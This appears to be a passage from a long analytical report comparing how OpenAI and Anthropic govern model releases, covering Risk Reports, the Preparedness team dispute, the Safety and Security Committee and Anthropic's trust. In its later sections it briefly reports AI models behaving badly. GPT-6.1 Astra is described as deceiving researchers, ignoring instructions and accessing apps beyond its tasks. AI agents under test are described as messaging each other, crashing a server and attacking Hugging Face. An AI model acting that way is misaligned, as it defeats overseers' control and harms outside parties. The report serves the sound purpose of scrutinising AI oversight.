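The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of Anthropic's directors, normally hear about the decision after the two officers have made it. They receive the internal criticism along with the report, so an expert's objection would reach them even if both officers had dismissed it. OpenAI's rules lack this useful protection. The LTBT can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic added these powers in April (Anthropic, 2026).

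The board and the LTBT must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO, when a marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a lab's model is acceptable because other companies' models already create most of the danger. The policy does not specify who decides whether the role was major. In practice, the chief executive and the RSO probably would, at least at first, because they see the report before the board does.

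The procedure also leaves a gap between Risk Reports, because Anthropic can release a new model in that time and the full sequence of drafting, criticism and approval applies only to the reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish an analysis of it. But the main safeguard on the decision to release it is the RSO's general duty to approve relevant deployments.

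When Anthropic uses a riskier model only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company recognising the extra risk, so staff might already have been using the model for weeks. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic has to review such internal decisions and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal use, a step the policy does not set out.

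Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report, in which it must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. With 200 readers, executives would still find it hard to hide a serious omission from everyone who might object.

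| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report |
| Who recommends? | The SAG | No separate body, but staff and usually outsiders comment on the draft |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone they designate | The chief executive and the RSO together |
| Can the safety lead block a release? | The Head of Preparedness has no formal veto | Yes, if "together" means that both must agree |
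| What can the board do? | The SSC can review a decision and the board can reverse it | The board and LTBT hear afterwards, but must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Can the safety lead appeal? | No formal route | No formal route |
| What does the public see? | Test results, reasoning and safeguards for major releases, possibly redacted | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, and analyses of much more capable models in between |
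| Who can change the rules? | The SAG recommends and the chief executive or their designee decides | The chief executive and RSO propose, and the board approves after consulting the LTBT |

The last row matters because a chief executive who cannot override a rule may try to change it. OpenAI approves changes to its Preparedness Framework the same way it approves releases, so the person a rule constrains can also approve changes to it, unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, the chief executive needs the board's approval. OpenAI's newer framework is somewhat stricter. Material changes to it go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

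### Small revisions

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were small and made for sensible reasons, but some loosened a rule soon after the company found it hard to follow.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the short interval led to rushed tests and that the lapse posed minimal risk. Both claims are plausible, and the company deserves credit for disclosing a delay that no outsider would have noticed. Still, a lab that extends its deadlines after missing them can comply with its policy without improving its testing.

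Changing a definition can have a larger effect, as happened with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The February 2026 version referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. This is harder to reach because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

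In July, Anthropic clarified the threshold again. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it level, then AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it. Under the July wording, this does not meet the threshold, because Anthropic wanted to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, according to a stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic kept moving the threshold to avoid meeting it. Anthropic may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the models of mid-July already met the threshold, although METR agreed with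 Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

### When a rival is less careful

Both companies have also changed how their rules work if a competitor takes fewer precautions. Under the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says such a release could greatly increase the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. An attacker refused by OpenAI's model could use the competitor's model instead.

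To lower its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened and publicly acknowledge the change. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 5 percent, and OpenAI's looser safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points. That increase seems negligible next to 5 percent, but if five labs each loosened their safeguards for the same reason, together they would add 1 percentage point, as much as the entire risk before the rival's release.

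Staying more protective than the rival is also easy if the rival is reckless. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stop half, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 51 percent and still meet that condition. The condition about overall risk would probably rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI's leadership also judges whether that condition is met, and the clause does not require the board's approval. Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point because it requires approval from the board and the LTBT when the argument from rivals plays a major role.

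Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the three conditions because it would at least let outsiders challenge the decision. But when the SAG judges whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. A careless competitor could therefore make the SAG more willing to recommend a release without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

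Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The new version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Of those recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments" and on which the company will grade itself.

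Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the best models, so the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

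The argument works only if losing the careful lab's influence would add more risk than stopping removes. Suppose the lab's models contribute 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models contribute 4, for a total of 6. If the lab stops, its 2 points disappear, but its rivals lose the benefit of its research and example, so their contribution rises. Stopping has made the world safer if their contribution rises to 5, but more dangerous if it rises to 7. The estimate of that increase comes from a company with a strong commercial interest in continuing.

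This calculation leaves out another benefit of a firm commitment. If a lab will certainly stop at a given threshold, its investors and staff have a reason to get the safeguards ready in time, and its rivals know they won't fall behind that lab by stopping too. If every lab promises to be careful only when the others are, each may wait for another to go first. Anthropic hopes its roadmap will create some of the same pressure, because the company would have to admit publicly that it had missed a goal.

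Anthropic did keep some commitments to delay, but they depend on its competitors. One applies if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must match their precautions or delay until it can.

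The policy does not require a delay in a close race if at least one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether any is. The company said it was preparing for this situation, which is also where commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. The policy does require a public account of the risks and, if the comparison with rivals was decisive, approval from the board and the LTBT.

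Anthropic has nevertheless stopped on its own in at least one respect. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

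The pause is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to pause, and it weakens the claim that a company in a race would lose too much by stopping alone. But a lab gives up less by pausing general release than by pausing development, because it can keep training models and using them internally. The policy also lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as the company made explicit in April. Anthropic can also resume once the chief executive and the RSO agree, unless one of the commitments about rivals applies.

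## What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, and what could outsiders verify?

OpenAI's published rules give the chief executive the final decision on a release, but they don't require the company to have a Preparedness team. In the May 2026 framework, the section on who is responsible for managing risk names two OpenAI companies and the board of one of them, but no team. OpenAI can therefore reorganise or dissolve the team without breaking a published rule. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved it. OpenAI denied this, and nobody outside the company could show who was right.

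### Three heads in three years

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, with Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as its first head. According to a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, it would be the company's main team for testing and forecasting catastrophic risks. It would also work out what protective measures OpenAI needed and write and maintain the company's safety framework. In an October 26 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described that framework as still in development. The first version came out in December, which may be why Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, dates the team to that month.

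Madry led the team for about nine months. The public learned of his move from Palazzolo's press report, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, a week after OpenAI had told its staff. The move came only days before the five senators sent their letter about OpenAI's safety promises. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If this one anonymous opinion is right, the team's power came from Madry's personal standing, just as the Superalignment team's compute had depended on Sutskever's.

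Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team in July 2024, and Tejal Patwardhan, one of its first members, ran it from day to day. Candela left the post even more quietly, writing on LinkedIn in April 2025 that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on an OpenAI healthcare team. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson said OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI gave this account sixteen months before the Financial Times reported that it had broken up the team.

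OpenAI does not seem to have replaced Candela quickly. In late December 2025 Altman advertised for a Head of Preparedness on X, warning that it would be "a stressful job", as Rogelberg reported. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. If nobody held the post between Candela and Scandinaro, it was empty for about ten months.

OpenAI publicised the team's creation and its search for a new head, but outsiders had to learn of the departures from leaks and a LinkedIn page. OpenAI's announcements therefore made the team look more stable than it was.

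Two other changes came before the August dispute. Early in 2026 OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president.

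### What OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned the team's areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI, which was preparing to go public at the time, reportedly called the change streamlining.

On August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to Engadget, which corrected its article and apologised (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). TNW published the denial above its original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

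The two accounts agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject and made senior people responsible for each part. Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness, which Engadget understood to be the only change to the team. TNW reported that he now works on the implications of self-improving AI. Neither outlet named a successor.

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the people doing this work are still a team, which depends partly on what counts as one. OpenAI says they share a manager, but Jain is also responsible for other safety work, and three groups can report to the same person without comparing their results. The Financial Times says they belong to different teams, but they could still meet every morning. OpenAI could be right that it kept the team even if the newspaper is right that the team no longer worked as one.

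Even the number of people affected was unclear. Engadget and TNW both relied on the Financial Times report, but Engadget wrote of "staff cuts" while TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

Losing the Head of Preparedness may also matter more than Engadget's phrase "a single change to leadership" suggests. OpenAI's May framework lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems as separate posts. If Jain now holds both, the company has one fewer senior person whose main job is to look for catastrophic risks. If someone else has taken over, OpenAI could have ended much of the dispute by naming them.

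### Should safety staff sit with the developers?

The best argument for dividing up a preparedness team is that its members would learn more. A central team often sees a model late, through reports written by the people who built it. A biologist who works beside the developers can notice an odd result the day it appears and suggest a fix while it is still easy to make. TNW adds that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for this reason. The subjects a preparedness team covers also have little in common, so an expert on pathogens can't do much to improve a test of hacking ability.

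One argument for a separate team is independence, because a specialist who reports to the head of a product has a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's arrangement avoids the worst of this conflict of interest if the research leads actually report to Jain, since they can then work alongside the developers without reporting to them.

But the same conflict could arise above Jain. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Heidecke. If Jain answers to that executive, the person who hears her objections is also responsible for keeping the research on schedule. One advantage is that an executive who runs both can stop a training run without persuading a colleague. But a disagreement between safety and research could also end before it reaches the chief executive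 or the board.

A separate team can also look at all the risks together. Suppose OpenAI would accept at most a 1 percent chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. The leads for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement each estimate a 0.4 percent chance in their area, and each reports that the model is well within the limit. The total is about 1.2 percent, which is over the limit. Some risks also involve more than one area. A model might give only modest help with biology but could help an attacker hack past the security checks at a company that sells DNA. Neither the biology lead nor the cybersecurity lead would necessarily count that risk.

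TNW's original article concluded that no single team at OpenAI now has an overview of all the risks. That conclusion leaves out the SAG, which reviews the findings in every area and could combine them. But the SAG is a committee that relies largely on what staff submit to it. If no lead has been asked to study how hacking could help a biological attack, the SAG will have no report on the subject to review.

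A sensible compromise would be to put most specialists with the developers and keep a small central group that compares their findings and can report directly to the chief executive and the board. OpenAI may already have something like this, since Jain and the SAG could together do the central group's job, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

### Did the safety staff still have power after July?

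Over the next two months, OpenAI found that a model might be critically dangerous, paused some of its training and cancelled a launch. These decisions are the strongest evidence that the company had not given up on preparedness, but nearly everything known about them comes from OpenAI or from unnamed sources in press reports.

The early warning about Astra came first, on August 7, about a week after the reported disbanding. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Someone at the company was evidently still testing models, interpreting the results cautiously and reporting them quickly to leadership.

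A team's tests still exist after the team is disbanded, and its former members still know how to run them. Any damage from the reorganisation would probably show up later, when a new kind of model needed new tests and nobody had the job of designing them.

Astra was also an easy case that even a weak preparedness function would probably have caught. When OpenAI confirmed the finding on September 1, it reported that the model had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In other tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and used them to break in. If, for illustration, a strong function would catch such a case 95 percent of the time and a weak one 80 percent, someone who was 50 percent confident that OpenAI's function was strong should be only 54 percent confident after this catch. Borderline results would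 be much more informative, but OpenAI has less reason to announce them.

A White House official confirmed part of the story, telling Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. This makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the delay for publicity. But the official was repeating what OpenAI had told the government, and did not say who inside the company had asked for the delay.

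The two-week training pause is hard to interpret. OpenAI announced it on August 18, the same day it denied disbanding the team. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research.

OpenAI did not publish the exact dates of the two-week pause, but it said in its September post that the pause came after the July break-in at Hugging Face. If the pause began in July, OpenAI may have ordered it before the reported disbanding and before anyone had the Astra results. In that case, the pause would be evidence that OpenAI reacted to an embarrassing accident, but little evidence of whether the reorganised preparedness staff could stop anything. OpenAI's account of its motives was also not entirely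 clear. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run is better evidence of its willingness to delay work than the two-week pause, because the hold lasted longer and was still in force in mid-August. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, after setting stricter safety and security requirements for it, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments. The run therefore waited at least ten days after OpenAI announced the hold. Work on products and other research continued during the hold, so the delay may have set OpenAI back a lot or only a little.

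OpenAI then released Astra on September 3, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced. This was 27 days after the first warning, but outsiders don't know how much of that time was delay, because OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra. The warning delayed the launch by about three weeks if the company had planned it for mid-August, or not at all if it had always planned to launch in early September.

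When Astra launched, OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no figure for Astra as it was before August 7, so outsiders can't tell how much of this large improvement came from the extra weeks and how much Astra already had.

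On September 28 OpenAI went further and confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had found that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

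This is the best evidence that safety staff still had power. It stopped a product OpenAI was preparing to sell. It also came two months after the reported disbanding, so it reflects the new arrangement.

It may nevertheless be weak evidence about the preparedness staff in particular, because the model's faults lay outside their three areas. Deceiving researchers and exceeding instructions are alignment failures, meaning the model did not behave as its makers intended, and OpenAI has other researchers who work on alignment. Those researchers could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra even if the Preparedness team no longer existed.

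The decision was also easier than it could have been. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them or opens their apps without permission, so releasing the model could have hurt the business. OpenAI also had other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two more models the week before. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and only the biology lead considered too dangerous.

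### Which documents would have settled it?

OpenAI almost certainly had records that could have answered most of these questions within an afternoon.

| Document | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Lists of the team's staff and managers in early July and late August | Whether the same people still worked together, and for whom |
| OpenAI's message to staff about the July change | Whether the company itself described the team as ending |
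| A list of who signs the risk findings in each area, and who combines them | Whether anyone was responsible for the whole picture |
| The order to pause training, with logs of the affected runs | When the pause began, what stopped and who decided |
| The SAG's advice on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, with the leadership's replies | Whether safety staff asked for the delays, and whether executives resisted |
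| The release schedule as it stood in July | How long the delays really were |

The staff lists would have been the easiest to publish. OpenAI could have removed the names and given only how many people worked full-time on preparedness before and after the change, and how many managers they had. These numbers would not help anyone build a weapon, and they would have shown whether the team still existed in any useful sense, though not whether executives listened to it.

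The SAG's advice would have shown the most about power, but it is also the most sensitive, because it may describe how to misuse a model. OpenAI could still have published when the group gave its advice, what it recommended and what the company did. Employees can already ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendations, so some of them may know whether it called for the August delay. Even so, one former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

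Older records would also be more trustworthy than new ones. Anyone writing a statement after the Financial Times called is responding to an accusation and can choose words to fit. A staff list from July 1 or a training log with automatic timestamps was created before anyone knew there would be a dispute, so it is much harder to alter to fit one side's account.

OpenAI's existing promises would probably not have produced any of these documents. Its promise to publish changes to the May framework covers only the text, and OpenAI can leave the post of Head of Preparedness empty without changing it.

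Two of OpenAI's newer plans could at least help an investigator find out who ordered the next pause. The revised Preparedness Framework that OpenAI promised in August could name the post responsible for each risk area and for the overall judgement. The safety documentation that it proposed for training runs in September could include a date and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

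## Can a board check the safety function?

Directors could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team within a day by asking for the records that outsiders could not see. Managers have little excuse for refusing such a request from directors, and directors can act on what they find. They are therefore better placed than anyone outside the company to check a safety lead's work, provided they hear about problems and are willing to act.

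### What a board needs

In the disagreement over the pathogen, the board first has to learn that the safety lead wants a delay. A briefing edited by the chief executive's office could leave that out. Directors are more likely to get a full account if the safety lead sends written advice to them and the chief executive at the same time.

At least one director needs to understand the evidence. A retired general or the head of a bank can ask whether the tests were thorough, but may not notice an evasive answer. A board without this expertise can hire advisers, as long as the company's managers don't choose them.

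Directors also need time. Suppose a director works 300 hours a year for the company, spends half of them on safety and reviews 12 major releases. That leaves about 12 hours per release, including meetings, to examine evidence that a team may have spent months producing. Staff who work only for the board could read much more of it.

Independence matters most when a delay is expensive. A director who holds a lot of stock, does business with the company or owes their seat to the chief executive has a reason to accept a reassuring answer. Even a well-informed, independent board achieves little unless it can hold back a release or replace the people in charge, which is much harder, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

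### The dismissal that failed

At that time a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors owed their loyalty to its mission, not to investors, so they were, on paper, freer than almost any other board to put safety first. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

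More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Although the board could dismiss a chief executive, it could not make anyone work for his replacement. If it had held out, it might have kept control of a nearly empty company while the same people did the same research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. That possibility gave even a director who cared only about safety a reason to give in.

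The episode is weaker evidence about disputes over safety, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The directors also gave employees almost no explanation. They might have kept more support if they could have pointed to a dangerous test result that Altman had ignored.

Employees would also accept a delayed launch much more readily than a new chief executive, so a board might well win a dispute about a release. But a chief executive who has survived one dismissal knows the board will hesitate to try again, and can therefore be slow to answer its questions.

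### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including Madry, then the Head of Preparedness. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman was therefore helping to lead a committee that was supposed to examine his own decisions as chief executive.

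Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

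This made the committee more independent and gave it a chair who could follow a technical argument. It still relied largely on management for information, because company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases. OpenAI also promised "regular engagement" with safety staff, but not that they could speak to the committee without their managers.

### What the attorneys general required

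The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26 percent stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change only after OpenAI accepted conditions.

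The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the rules for board oversight of safety at OpenAI. The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive any safety information the company's board receives.

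The memorandum also promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be a much stronger check than the Preparedness Framework written six months earlier, under which the chief executive decides and the committee reviews. But a separate contract defines the right, and OpenAI had not published the relevant terms by September 2026. The terms might require the committee to approve each major launch, so that a launch could not go ahead while the committee was still asking questions. They might instead let every launch proceed unless the committee objects, and a busy or poorly informed committee would then approve models by default.

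Someone outside OpenAI can enforce these conditions, which is an unusual strength. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority, senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and either side can take a dispute to court. If OpenAI quietly weakened the SSC, as a company can do with an ordinary board committee, it would risk a lawsuit from the state.

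Observers disagreed about how much the conditions would matter. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that under them the committee would have a "pretty active role". Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control illusory in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

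The two boards have nearly the same members, which is one reason for doubt. At first, Kolter was the only director who sat on just the foundation's board. The others are supposed to ignore profit when they discuss safety but consider it when they discuss almost everything else. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI must train them each year in their separate duties, but its own compliance chief helps provide the training.

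The foundation also has money at stake. Its OpenAI shares were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation would have about $2 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors could sincerely believe the money would do more good than the delay.

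### A second independent director

OpenAI had a year to find at least one more director who would serve only on the foundation's board. In the meantime, it appointed two people to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, so he is unusually well qualified to notice when a safety test has missed something. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

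Christiano kept his job as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, but will stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means the government has lost an expert's help with testing while he gives some of his time to OpenAI's committee.

His appointment satisfies the condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which required two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. On a strict reading, someone who was already a director in 2025 should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap more than adding a newcomer does. If the SSC's three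 other members from 2024 are still on it, three of its five members sit on both boards.

### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

The SSC has delayed models, but it is not known to have publicly stopped one. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Kolter said the committee could request delays, but would not say whether it had ever done so because its proceedings were confidential. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

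This testimony is good evidence against Weissman's view that the nonprofit never does anything. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for short delays that mattered little to them. Without the names of the models and the length of each delay, outsiders can't tell a three-month dispute over biological weapons from a week spent waiting for a missing table.

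The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra does not settle the question either. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described the decision as OpenAI's own, and the head of safety systems explained it publicly. The committee may have insisted on the cancellation or only heard about it afterwards.

Astra should have been a harder case for the committee, because OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity before its framework contained a standard for Critical safeguards. The committee's approval alone would be weak evidence that it had reviewed the model carefully. It would be more useful to know when the members first saw the test results, what they asked for, and whether they made OpenAI add any protection it had not already planned.

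The break-in at Hugging Face tested whether warnings reach the committee. Not For Private Gain's timeline, based largely on OpenAI's disclosures, begins in May 2026, when a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents in separate tests were exchanging messages. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The attack followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

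Directors might have stopped those tests if they had known about the messages or the crash, but the coalition could not establish whether anyone told them. OpenAI afterwards assigned the SSC to oversee the investigation. These models caused harm while OpenAI was still testing them, so a committee that mainly sees finished models before launch could easily miss this kind of danger.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. The committee could get staff through the memorandum, which requires the company to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the company and the foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. If the committee still has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the foundation's board has not insisted on them.

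### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), to choose most of its directors. The trust owns a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they elect their own successors for one-year terms. In October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

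Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a launch that is a month away. If the chief executive found a way round the safety lead's veto, the trust would have to persuade its directors to intervene, or replace them with people who would. It might not need to replace them, since directors who know the trust can remove them have a reason to listen to it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can also block some important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

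The trust has also been slow to fill vacancies. A director it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to a LessWrong post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*. For about five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust had no majority in practice. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. He could have won a vote on safety against all of the trust's directors if the other two directors chosen by shareholders had supported him and he had no conflict of interest.

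Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this. They have experience running institutions and advising governments, but none of the four made their name in AI safety, so they would probably struggle to find a flaw in a Risk Report by themselves.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust powers that partly make up for this. The trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. They see the report with almost nothing removed. The trust therefore does not need the chief executive's permission to seek the expertise it lacks.

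The trust can also make some outside reviews compulsory. Anthropic must get one if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information, and the trustees can decide for themselves that too much is missing. But reviewers normally get the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. In a fast-moving case, their criticism could arrive after the launch.

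Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience of how a company proves to a sceptical regulator that a product is safe, but he also runs one of the world's largest drug companies. Neither man has the technical background of Kolter or Christiano.

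The board has a source of information besides the chief executive. It receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one director must receive it directly.

### The founders' share

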